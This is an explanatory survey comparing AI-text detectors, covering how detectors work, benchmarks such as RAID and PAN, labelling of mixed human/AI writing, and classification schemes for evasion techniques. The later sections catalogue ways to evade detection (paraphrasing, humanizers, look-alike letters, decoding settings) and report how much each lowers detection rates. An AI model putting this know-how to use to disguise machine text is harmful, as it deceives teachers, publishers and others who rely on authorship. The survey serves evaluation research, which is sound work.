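# Comparing AI-text detectors: shared benchmarks, classification schemes and their limits

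## Why detector accuracy figures are hard to compare

AI-text detectors are meant to tell, from a finished text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Demand for them grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and universities and publishers now use them, most often to check whether students or authors wrote their own work. Companies such as GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai sell detectors, and academic groups publish others for free. Many makers claim accuracy of 99% or more, but the tests behind these figures differ so much that the detector with the higher figure is often not the better one.

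A generator is a system that produces text, together with its settings and prompt (the written instruction it is given). The definition includes the settings and prompt because the same model writes differently under a different prompt or a different rule for choosing words. Most generators today are large language models, which use patterns from very large collections of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and write one word at a time. A detector is a tool or person that judges whether a text came from a human or a machine. An evasion technique is any change to a text, or to how it is produced, that makes a detector less likely to flag it. Paraphrasing is the best-known example, and some companies sell evasion software called humanizers. When evaluators use an evasion technique to test a detector, they call it an attack.

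### How detectors work

Statistical detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. The best-known signal is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. For a text of n words, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each word, given the words before it. Machine text is usually more predictable than human text, so its perplexity is usually lower. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity with the open model LLaMA 7B. Human texts averaged 9.1, ChatGPT's 3.4 and GPT-4's 5.0. But texts generated by MPT-30B averaged 14.0, so a detector that looked only for low perplexity would tend to classify them as human.

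Later statistical methods compare probabilities. DetectGPT (2023) makes slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether a language model assigns them a lower probability than the original, as it usually does with machine text. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two models assign to the text. These methods need no labelled examples, but they need a language model to compute the probabilities. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) notes that they perform worse when the true generator is unknown or someone has edited the text.

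To build a classifier, a developer collects texts labeled "human" or "machine" and trains a model (often RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model) to tell them apart. Classifiers do very well when the test texts resemble the training texts, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026). Many of their problems arise when the test texts differ from the training texts.

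Watermark and provenance checks work only if the generator's operator takes part. A watermarking generator shifts its word choices towards a hidden pattern, and a detector with the key looks for that pattern. A provenance record is metadata that accompanies the text, sometimes with a cryptographic signature. If a generator leaves out the watermark, nobody can add one to its output later.

Human readers judge whether a text is AI-written by its style, its errors and whether it makes sense. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from NIST, the US standards agency, cites two 2023 studies of how well they do this. In one, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on language and subject. In the other, readers did no better than chance.

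NIST divides detection into three classes: provenance data detection, automated content-based detection and human-assisted detection. Statistical detectors and classifiers both fall under automated content-based detection, and watermark checks fall under provenance data detection. The third class covers people who supplement automated tools, so a teacher who reads an essay unaided is strictly outside it. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) restates that division, then sorts the literature into linguistic and statistical analysis, deep learning, and metadata. It lists DetectGPT under deep learning, whereas NIST's 2024 overview, published seven months earlier, gives it as an example of a hand-built statistical formula that needs no training.

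### Two kinds of error

Most automated detectors give each text a score and label it machine-written if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a machine text that it does not flag. The counts below are invented to illustrate one detector at one threshold.

| | Flagged as machine | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
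| Human texts | 20 (false positives) | 980 | 1,000 |
| Machine texts | 700 | 300 (false negatives) | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts caught, is 70%. If the developer lowers the threshold, the detector catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones.

No detector can avoid this trade-off as long as people and machines sometimes write the same things. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the limit. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human source produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI source does. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| over all possible texts. TV is 0 when the two sources write identically and 1 when no text could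 come from both. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector errs on 5% of texts. The limit depends on the human writers and the generator, and Schnell argues that neither human nor AI prose has a single distribution that would fix it.

### Two vendors

Suppose vendor A tests its detector on unedited essays from one old model and reports that it catches 95% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Vendor B tests on paraphrased texts from several new models and reports that its detector catches 60% at a false positive rate of 1%. On 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts like those each vendor used, A would wrongly flag 50 human texts and miss 50 machine texts, while B would wrongly flag 10 and miss 400. Overall accuracy would be 95% for A and 79.5% for B, so most buyers would choose A.

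Detector A's detection rate of 95% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% and detector B's 60% at an FPR of 1% don't show which detector is better. Even if both vendors had used the same texts, either detector could be ahead at either FPR. Raising A's threshold to bring its FPR down to 1% can't increase its detection rate, so A would catch at most 95% there, while B would catch at least 60% at an FPR of 5%. The vendors also used different texts. On B's paraphrased texts, at an FPR of 1%, A might catch 30%, which would make B much better, or 75%, which would make A better. Both outcomes are consistent with everything the vendors published.

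Accuracy figures for the same detector can differ because they come from different test texts. GPTZero reports 99.3% accuracy and a detection rate of 98.8% on 3,000 texts it chose itself, half written by humans and half by machines. Its reported false positive rate of 0.24% amounts to about four of the 1,500 human texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero on abstracts published between 2023 and 2025 that a language model had rewritten, and GPTZero missed 38.4% of them. Both results may well be right, because the second set included light rewrites of human abstracts, which are harder to catch than texts a machine wrote from scratch.

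A comparison can show that one detector is better than another only if both were tested with the same labels, types and lengths of text, generators, evasion techniques, threshold and measure.

Labels affect accuracy figures because many texts are written partly by a person and partly by an AI. Pangram's detector flagged 64.4% of the lightly rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in Karr and colleagues' test. That figure is a detection rate if the evaluator labels those texts "machine", but a false accusation rate if the label is "human, with permitted help". *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues more generally that the target labels for a text depend on the definition of "AI-generated". Some detectors also return a third answer, "Mixed". The research group Epoch AI found that counting it as a detection cut Pangram's miss rate on texts that imitate an author's style from 10.1% to 6.1%.

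The type of text can change the result just as much. On original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, although some of those authors may have used AI without saying so. Schnell compares two older studies of essays by non-native English writers. In one, seven public detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays from an English-language test. In the other, researchers built detectors specifically for graduate-admission essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. NIST also cites several studies in which detectors did little better than chance on short texts. Comparing long human texts with short machine texts partly measures length, so *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cuts the human texts to match the machine texts in its length analysis.

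A and B differ most visibly in their generators and evasion techniques. Detectors often work best on text from the generators they were trained on, as both NIST publications warn. Pangram's miss rate on the 2023 to 2025 rewrites rose from 13.5% to 96.6% after Karr and colleagues ran the texts through one commercial humanizer.

A detector's accuracy also depends on its threshold, the score at which it labels a text AI-written, and this is easy to overlook. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors in their released settings on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release. Some detectors wrongly flagged none of these texts, while Log-rank, a simple statistical method, flagged all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, fitted Log-rank's threshold to labelled training texts before testing it. It then classified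 88% of a balanced test set correctly, so it can have wrongly flagged at most about a quarter of the human texts. The threshold probably explains much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it because the two studies used different texts.

Choosing a better threshold can't fix every detector. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages and generally scored human text higher than machine text. *READER* (2026) compares a new detector with 15 others, using the thresholds that work best for those 15 on the test set, which real users could not find in advance.

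Detector figures are also hard to compare because studies use different measures. Accuracy depends on the mix of human and machine texts in the test. AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, does not depend on a threshold. TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of machine texts caught when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a stated share of human texts. In Li and colleagues' test, Log-rank had an AUROC of 0.947 but caught only 36% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%.

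Vendors can update commercial detectors without notice, so Epoch AI recorded which versions it tested. Vendors and testers can also disagree about how to read a detector's output. GPTZero claims that University of Chicago researchers took its score from the wrong field of its interface. The company reran their benchmark itself and ranked its own product first.

### The case for shared tests

Proposals for standardisation include benchmarks and classification schemes, which serve different purposes. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts with rules for scoring detectors on them. Tests on one benchmark, RAID, showed that detectors claimed to be 99% accurate are easily fooled. A classification scheme defines classes for sorting texts, generators, detectors or evasion techniques, but contains no texts itself. NIST, for example, divides detection into three kinds.

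MGTEVAL is a software platform that lets users load their own texts, choose a generator, apply any of 12 attacks and score 26 detectors in the same way. Two users who follow its procedure can still get figures that aren't comparable if they choose different texts. An official standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts through a formal procedure. It may fix vocabulary or prescribe a test method. NIST's 2024 overview describes techniques and points to international bodies for such standards, but is not one itself.

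The argument for shared benchmarks and classification schemes can be set out as follows.

1. Error rates describe a detector together with the texts, generators, evasion techniques and threshold of the test, and never the detector alone.
2. Developers and researchers mostly build their own tests, and they build them differently.
3. A gap between two published figures may therefore come from the tests and have nothing to do with the detectors.
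4. If evaluators run all detectors on the same labelled texts, and set every threshold by the same rule, any gap too large to be chance comes from the detectors.
5. No set of texts covers every generator, genre and evasion technique, so evaluators need agreed classes in order to state what a result covers.
6. A detector that does well on a benchmark's texts of a given class will also do well on other texts of that class.
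7. Shared benchmarks, together with agreed classes, therefore let a buyer pick the better detector for a particular use.

The sections that follow test these premises. Premises 1 to 3 already look secure given the spread of results above, and Dugan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both built their tools in response to premise 2. The argument depends most on premise 6, which has the least support. Dugan and colleagues concede that developers who compete on a public benchmark will specialise in what it contains, even without training on its examples, and that its texts will go out of date as generators improve.

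*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that benchmarks should be recipes for producing test texts rather than fixed datasets, because fixed collections age quickly and rarely specify the institution, the evidence available to the decision-maker, or the consequence of an error. The objection is serious, but evaluators who follow a recipe in different years will produce different texts, and premise 4 requires the texts to be the same.

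## What counts as human, machine and mixed text

A detector's error rate depends on how evaluators label the test texts, and most tests use only two labels. For example, in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), a contest run by the text forensics workshop series PAN, teams must mark each text as human-authored (0) or machine-authored (1).

Two labels are enough when a person wrote every word alone, or when a model wrote the whole text from a short prompt. They can't settle cases like these:

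- A student writes an essay, and a model polishes the wording.
- A model drafts a report, and a person edits it.
- A researcher writes an abstract in Portuguese, and a model translates it into English.
- A person writes the opening paragraph, and a model continues from there.

The model chose every English word in the translated abstract but contributed none of the ideas. Evaluators will label it "machine" if they classify text by who chose the words, and "human" if they classify it by whose work it is.

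Evaluators can leave mixed texts out, as NIST does with co-written text, or apply a rule for labelling them. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) counted machine drafts as machine-written even after a person had edited them, so a tool that called an edited draft human scored a miss. None of its 14 tools caught every edited or paraphrased draft. Some of those misses would be correct answers under a rule that enough editing makes a text the editor's own. *Heads we win, tails you lose*, which opposes AI detection in education, rejects the two-class label as a false dichotomy that leaves no room for work people do with AI.

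### PAN's seven levels

Even when texts are purely human or purely machine-written, the difficulty of telling them apart depends on how the evaluator poses the question. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) orders the possible questions from easiest to hardest. In the first six, the detector gets two texts and knows which combinations of human and machine authorship are possible, while in the seventh it gets only one text.

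| Level | What the detector may be given |
|---|---|
| 1 | One human text and one machine text |
| 2 | One of each, or two texts by the same person |
| 3 | One of each, or two machine texts |
| 4 | One of each, two texts by the same person, or two machine texts |
| 5 | One of each, two texts by the same person, or two texts by different people |
| 6 | Any of the pairs above |
| 7 | A single text, human or machine |

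The difficulty of each level depends on what a pair may contain. At level 1 the detector calls the text with the higher score machine-written, so it needs no threshold. If evaluators draw the pairs at random, its share of correct answers equals its AUROC. At level 2 the pair may contain no machine text, so the detector must also decide whether the two texts differ enough. Any two human texts in a pair have the same author, so a clear difference in style suggests that a machine wrote one of them. At level 4 two similar texts could both be human or both be machine-written, so similarity no longer shows that both are human. At level 5 two human texts may have different authors, so a difference in style is no longer enough to identify machine text. At level 7 the detector gets a single text, and every answer depends on the threshold.

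One level is clearly harder than another only if it allows everything the other does and more. Level 4 extends both level 2 and level 3, but levels 2 and 3 simply allow different pairs, and there is no stated reason why one should be harder. PAN used level 1 in 2024, found that detectors handled it easily, and moved its two-class subtask to level 7 in 2025. An accuracy of 95% is a much stronger result at level 7 than at level 1.

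Bevendorff and colleagues note that the ordering ignores mixed authorship, so a polished draft has no place at any of the seven levels.

### PAN's six degrees of collaboration

In 2025, PAN covered mixed texts in a separate contest called subtask 2. The organisers sorted texts into six classes by who is ethically and intellectually accountable for them. They assembled 502,335 examples, mostly from existing datasets: 288,918 for training, 72,661 for development and 140,756 for the final test. Twenty-one teams entered detectors on time, and one entered late.

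*mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025) describes the winner, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The winner reached an F1 of 0.65, against 0.48 for the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa. For each class, F1 combines recall, the share of the class's texts that the detector recognises, and precision, the share of its answers for that class that are right. The organisers averaged F1 over the six classes with equal weight. The winner's accuracy was higher, at 74.1%, because the classes it did worst on include the smallest.

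The table shows the winner's results on the test texts, with its most frequent mistake for each class.

| Class | Test texts | Recall | Most frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 34,509 | 62.7% | Machine-polished (33.4%) |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | 43,154 | 85.2% | Machine-humanized (6.4%) |
| Machine-written, then machine-humanized | 25,234 | 68.2% | Machine-polished (23.6%) |
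| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | 22,802 | 73.5% | Machine-humanized (13.2%) |
| Deeply mixed | 12,500 | 94.8% | Machine-polished (1.8%) |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | 2,557 | 2.4% | Machine-polished (39.2%) |

The winning system labelled a third of the purely human texts as polished. It also often labelled humanized machine text as polished human text, perhaps because a model produced the final wording in both. It recognised only 61 of the 2,557 machine drafts that people had edited, and no team's system recognised even 10% of them. Bevendorff and colleagues say that detectors mostly confused these drafts with humanized text, but the winning system labelled them polished more often (1,002 times) than humanized (746 times).

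Bevendorff and colleagues link the weak results on edited drafts to the small number of training examples, 1,368. But the number of training examples can't explain why deeply mixed text, with only 14,910, was the easiest class, while humanized text, with 91,232, was much harder. A more likely explanation is that all 12,500 deeply mixed test texts came from one earlier contest, whose organisers used a single model to generate the machine sentences. Detectors could score well by recognising that source, without learning anything general about mixed writing.

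The six classes also leave out translation and purely machine-written text, which the organisers removed from their data. For a small additional collection, the organisers wrote drafts, had GPT-4o polish them, and then edited the results. These texts fit none of the six classes, and no team classified more than 48% of them correctly.

The winner's error rate depends heavily on which classes count as human. If a university bans all AI help, only fully human texts count as human. The winner then wrongly flags 12,883 of 34,509 human texts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 37.3%, and catches 96.0% of the other texts. If the university allows polishing, polished drafts also count as human, and only predictions of the other four classes count as flags. The same predictions then give an FPR of 6.4% and a detection rate of 83.2%.

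Subtask 2 drew many entries but did not return the next year, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). PAN's main detection contest still has only two classes.

### Two readings of one flag

Karr and colleagues show the same dependence in commercial detectors. They collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each: a rewrite based only on the abstract, a rewrite that also drew on the article, and a new abstract written from the article. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored every version, and a score of 0.50 or more counted as a flag.

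| Share flagged, 2013–15 / 2023–25 | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0.0% / 14.9% | 0.0% / 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% / 80.1% | 37.6% / 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article | 80.1% / 82.1% | 45.4% / 51.2% |
| New, written from the article | 97.4% / 97.3% | 84.3% / 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues give two readings of the rewrites made from the abstract alone. Under Reading A, the text is AI-written because a model produced the wording. Under Reading B, it is human work because the author supplied the ideas and the model only polished the prose. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older rewrites, which is a detection rate under Reading A and a false positive rate under Reading B.

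Whether these rewrites count as human or machine text also changes which detector looks better. Pangram flags 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%, so Pangram does better if they count as machine text, and GPTZero is safer if they count as human because it wrongly flags fewer authors. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't remove the problem, since it lowers Pangram's flag rate on the recent rewrites only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

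Which reading applies depends on the institution's rules. A ban on all generative AI implies Reading A. Rules that allow help with grammar and clarity but forbid ghostwriting fall between the two readings. To apply them, staff need evidence of how the author worked, which neither detector provides. The experiment doesn't fully match Reading B either. The prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and required at least some changes, without limiting them to corrections. Karr and colleagues concede that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar checking, so the flag rates for grammar help could be lower.

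Their main conclusion is that honest AI editing carries a higher risk of sanction than disguising machine text with a humanizer. They warn against treating the flag rate for light edits and the miss rate for humanized text as the same kind of error, because a flag is an error only if the text is labeled human, and a miss only if it is labeled machine. The conclusion holds if it compares only flag rates, since the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the light rewrites but fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites after humanizing. Whether the light rewrites were honest still depends on the rules.

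The labels on original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are uncertain too, since nobody knows which authors used AI. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. But neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, in theology or any other field. If the difference is due to authors using AI, many of the flags on recent theology abstracts were correct.

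### Finer scales

A scheme with more classes could separate polishing from ghostwriting. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) use four in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*: human-written, low AI involvement (a model corrects or polishes the surface), high AI involvement (a model reorganises the argument and its expression) and fully AI-generated. They credit the content of a low-involvement text to its human author. For a high-involvement text, they suggest crediting the content to the human and the structure to the AI.

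This scheme sometimes conflicts with PAN's. Zhao and colleagues made their "fully AI" texts by giving a model a brief opening from a human document and having it write the rest. PAN puts such texts in a separate class, "human-initiated, then machine-continued". PAN also gives humanized machine text its own class, whereas Zhao and colleagues keep a text's original label after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, has rewritten it. They reason that paraphrasing disguises a text without adding to the AI's involvement. That is hard to accept for lightly polished drafts, which stay "low AI" even though DIPPER changes much of their wording and order.

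Other schemes give each text two labels. *D2C-Routing* (2026) uses labels from HART, a dataset that separately records whether a text's content and expression came from a human or an AI. A polished essay has human content and AI expression, and so does the translated abstract, which therefore gets a sensible label for the first time. A machine draft that a person rewrote has AI content and human expression. *D2C-Routing* argues that a single "AI-likeness" score cannot show whether content or expression caused a high value. RACE, the detector in *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), instead separates a text's creator from its editor. Neither scheme records how much the editor changed, so a text with one corrected comma and a fully rewritten text can get the same labels.

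### Shares of machine-written words

EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily an AI edited a text, gives each text one score. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts scoring below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. Fixed thresholds like these are hard to justify across genres and models. Zhao and colleagues measured the edit distance between human originals and their AI versions, meaning the share of characters that had to change. The value that best separated low from high AI involvement was 0.233 for news edited by GPT-4o, but 0.678 for short stories edited by Claude Sonnet 4.

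Different kinds of editing can also produce the same score. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as S = Q × M, where Q is the share of words that the AI edited and M is the average strength of those edits, from 0 to 1. S is 0.2 both when a model changes every word slightly (Q = 1, M = 0.2) and when it replaces one word in five with something quite new (Q = 0.2, M = 1). The paper's detector therefore estimates both parts for each word.

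To train the detector, they matched each edited text with its human original. An unchanged word counts as unedited, an inserted word gets strength 1, and a replacement gets a higher strength the less it resembles the original word in context. Deleted words leave nothing to label, so the method registers little or no editing when a model only cuts a text. The detector finds edited words fairly well (AUROC 0.885), but its strength estimates for individual replacements correlate only weakly with the reference values (0.384).

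Researchers also count "machine words" in different ways. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, label every word of a sentence as AI once a model has edited the sentence. If a model changes two words in a twenty-word sentence, their method counts twenty machine words, while Bao and colleagues' method counts two.

Bsharat and colleagues built their benchmark, OpAI-Bench, to test whether the share of machine-edited text predicts detection. They took 15,722 human documents and had models revise each in eight steps, raising the share of edited sentences from 0% to 100%. The steps used five operations: polishing, paraphrasing, changing the style, compressing and expanding. On news articles, the detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.7% of the untouched originals, 48.5% after a model had polished 15% of the sentences, and 23.9%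 after it had edited all of them. Other detectors behaved differently, but few improved steadily as the share grew. At equal shares, compressed text was generally harder to detect than expanded text.

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) similarly found, on another set of mixed texts, that the type and direction of edits explained more of the detectors' behavior than the amount of surface editing, which explained little. An evaluator who reports only the machine share therefore leaves out some of the main causes of a detector's errors.

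### Records of the writing process

Zhao and colleagues argue that AI involvement describes how someone wrote a text, and that nobody can read it directly from a detector's score. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) goes further and calls the idea of text production behind such detectors obsolete, because people now work with AI in so many ways. If both are right, the best label is a record of what people and AI each contributed to the text.

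Benchmark builders can keep such a record because they control how they produce the texts. Zhao and colleagues take their labels from the instructions they gave the model. Bsharat and colleagues save all nine versions of each document. They also had models produce each version by editing the human original directly, which kept the schedule of shares and operations but removed the repeated editing. Detection results then changed more smoothly from version to version, so writing history also affects detection. Their histories are artificial, though, because every document goes through the same operations in the same order, and few people write like that.

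Karr and colleagues recommend that decisions about people weigh drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's explanation, and treat a detector's output as weak evidence at most. This approach fits most institutions' rules better than any score, because it can show whether a model corrected a student's argument or supplied it. But students can lose or invent drafts, and a publisher that receives only a finished manuscript has no history to check.

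Shared benchmarks need agreed classes, but these schemes classify texts differently. Evaluators can work around this by recording each text's history and publishing results for every combination of author, editor and operation. Institutions could then merge the classes to match their own rules, as in the calculation on PAN's results, and every detector would still be tested on the same texts. This only works when evaluators know a text's history, which they usually don't for writing published from 2023 onwards. As a result, the most realistic test texts often have the least certain labels.

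## How generators and evasion techniques are classified

A human or machine label does not record which model wrote a machine text, what settings it used, or whether someone later altered the text to evade a detector. Evaluators need agreed names for the generators and evasion techniques in a test before they can state what its results cover. Researchers classify generators in broadly similar ways but agree much less about evasion techniques, and some count as an attack what others treat as an ordinary setting.

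### Generators

Evaluators most often sort generators by model. Dugan and colleagues used 11 models for RAID, and Bevendorff and colleagues used 14 for PAN's two-class contest in 2025. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses four for a benchmark of about 235,000 texts that imitates everyday conditions such as unusual prompts, revisions and spelling mistakes. A detector's scores can vary greatly between models. On the DetectRL texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 for Claude and between 0.88 and 0.97 for the other three models. Wu and colleagues suspect that differences in training data, architecture and training method explain the gap, but could not check because most of these models are closed.

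The effect of model size is harder to study. RAID includes only the largest model from each family, so a small model such as GPT-2 XL also differs from a large one such as LLaMA 2 70B in age and training. PAN's list has more closely matched pairs, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Generators are also classified as base or instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned or chat model has been trained further to follow requests. RAID includes both versions of three models, which isolates the effect of that training. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPTZero detected 29% of the texts from the base version of Mistral and 96% from the chat version.

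This two-way split may already be too coarse. PAN's 2025 list includes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The same organisers had earlier found o1 much harder to detect when detectors had trained only on other models. In 2025 its texts were not particularly hard to detect. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that texts from GPT-4.5 in the training data may have helped, or that 300 o1 texts were too few.

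Decoding settings control how software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of words already in the text. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues ran six open models under all four combinations of greedy decoding or sampling, with and without the penalty. They ran the five closed models under only two settings, because those models don't offer the same penalty. This gives 34 pairings of model and decoding setting. The penalty alone cut detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

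Prompts vary at least as much. Dugan and colleagues wrote one template per type of text, in chat and non-chat versions, and deliberately did not specify a length or style. For PAN's essays, GPT-4o first summarised a human text and described its style, and other models then wrote a new text from those notes. The table compares the categories that the three collections distinguish. "Obfuscation" is PAN's word for an evasion technique.

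| Property | RAID | DetectRL | PAN 2025, two-class task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 11 | 4 | 14 |
| Base or instruction-tuned | Both, with three matched pairs | No separate classes | No separate classes |
| Decoding | Four settings | Not a test condition | Not in the released data; a raised temperature counts as an obfuscation |
| Prompt | One template per type of text | Alternative prompts count as attacks | Not in the released data; unusual prompts count as obfuscations |
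| Type of text | Eight, including recipes and poetry | Abstracts, news, stories, reviews | Essays, news, fiction |

The task page for PAN's contest, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), lists the fields for each training text: an identifier, the text, the model, the label and the genre. PAN kept the same fields in 2026. A team can use these fields to check whether its detector misses GPT-4o texts, but not whether it misses texts generated at a high temperature.

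MGTEVAL does better because Li and colleagues designed it to store the model, a prompt identifier and the decoding settings with each text it generates. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports the settings for its 15,000 Mistral-7B answers, including a temperature of 0.7. But it uses only one set of settings, so its results don't show the effect of changing them.

### Five schemes for evasion techniques

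Dugan and colleagues list 11 evasion techniques without grouping them. DetectRL groups ten into four classes: prompt attacks, paraphrase attacks, perturbation (small errors and substitutions) and data mixing (combining sentences from several sources). *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests eight kinds of detector against 12 techniques, sorted mainly by when the evader acts. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) sorts 18 techniques by the unit of text that changes. In 2025, PAN's organisers applied seven obfuscations of their own in addition to those that contestants submitted.

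| Scheme | Classes | Stage, relative to generation | Unit changed | Can cleaning undo the change? | What the evader knows of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 11 techniques, no groups | After | Characters, words, layout, whole text | Some character and spacing changes | Nothing |
| DetectRL | Prompt, paraphrase, perturbation, data mixing | Before and after | Characters up to whole text | Look-alike letters, in part | Not part of the scheme |
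| Stumbling Blocks | Editing, paraphrasing, prompting, co-generating | Before, during and after | Characters up to several sentences | Some editing techniques | Nothing |
| PAN 2025 | Seven obfuscations, no groups | Before, during and after | Whole text | No | Not part of the scheme |
| Teja and colleagues | Character, word, sentence | After | Characters, words, sentences | Some character changes | Everything, by their own account |

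Sorting evasion techniques by stage shows what an evader needs to use them. In Stumbling Blocks, editing and paraphrasing need no access to the generator, prompting needs the ability to write prompts, and co-generating needs some control over decoding. Three of the 12 techniques span more than one stage, because they start before or during generation and need another step once the text is complete.

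None of the five schemes sorts techniques by whether cleaning can undo them. That column of the table draws on *Attacking Only Half the Data*, which reports how well simple software could reverse several attacks. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of documents with invisible characters, 31% of those with look-alike letters, and none of those with synonym swaps or paraphrasing. It also exactly restored none of the documents with extra spaces, but all nine detectors regained 90% to 100% of their usual detection rate after cleaning. An evaluator mostly cares whether detection recovers, so extra spaces belong with the reversible techniques.

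The same experiments show that two benchmarks can use one name for different techniques. Cleaning the text restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its usual rate on RAID's look-alike letter attack, but to only 16% to 91% on DetectRL's, because DetectRL's attack also swaps words.

The schemes cover only evaders who know either nothing about a detector or everything about it. Dugan and colleagues assume one attempt and no knowledge of the detector, and Wang and colleagues also rule out any access to it. Teja and colleagues describe their evader as having complete access to the detector's design and parameters, although attacks such as typing errors and changes of tense need no such access. The schemes omit the person in between, who can run a text through a public detector as often as they like. Dugan and colleagues expect evaders to turn to repeated queries, and Teja and colleagues leave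 such attacks to future work.

### Techniques that fit two classes

PAN's organisers classed a raised temperature as an obfuscation when they tested it on DeepSeek-R1, whereas RAID treats all decoding settings as part of the generator and counts their results in its figures for unattacked text. If an evasion technique is any change that makes a detector less likely to flag a text, the raised temperature hardly qualifies, because it had no significant effect on PAN's detectors. RAID's repetition penalty clearly does, although Dugan and colleagues class it as a neutral setting. RAID's "accuracy without attacks" therefore includes a condition that many evaluators would call an attack.

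Prompts are also hard to classify, because a style instruction can be part of ordinary generation or a way to evade detection. DetectRL's prompt attacks steer a model towards a more human style. PAN's organisers also asked for particular styles in their ordinary texts, and for one set of essays they told the models to mask their own style. Yet they counted five other, more unusual writing instructions as obfuscations. This made their results harder to interpret. In one "obfuscated" subset, 57% of the texts came from the ordinary essay prompt, and Bevendorff and colleagues say that separating its effect from that of the other obfuscations needs further analysis.

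Machine paraphrasing is an attack, but it also generates new text. When a model paraphrases a GPT-4 text, the final wording comes from the paraphraser, and the GPT-4 text serves as its prompt. RAID still lists the result under GPT-4. Dugan and colleagues used the same T5-based paraphraser for all 11 generators, and one older detector, trained on GPT-2 text, did better after the paraphrasing. They suspect this is because GPT-2 and T5 date from the same period and were trained on similar data. An evaluator who recorded only the first generator could not explain such a result.

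A single model can also fill several roles in one study. Baidya and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, as a detector by asking it to classify texts. It was also one of five unfamiliar generators and the tool that rewrote texts to evade detection.

Grammar correction and light editing are harder still to classify, because only the writer's purpose separates an attack from ordinary practice. One of RAID's attacks changes the text to British spelling, which British writers use every day. DetectRL treats machine text polished by a model as a paraphrase attack, but counts paraphrased human text as "real-world human writing".

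Junchao Wu, the lead author of DetectRL, later used a narrower definition of attacks. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in eight languages, counts only paraphrasing and perturbation as attacks and moves polishing to a separate group, refinement operations, with expanding and condensing. Human text refined by a model gets a third label, because Wu and colleagues consider such help generally acceptable. Machine text refined by a model is still labelled machine. The third label made the task harder, and the best detector's average F1 was 87.7%, compared with 95.6% with two labels.

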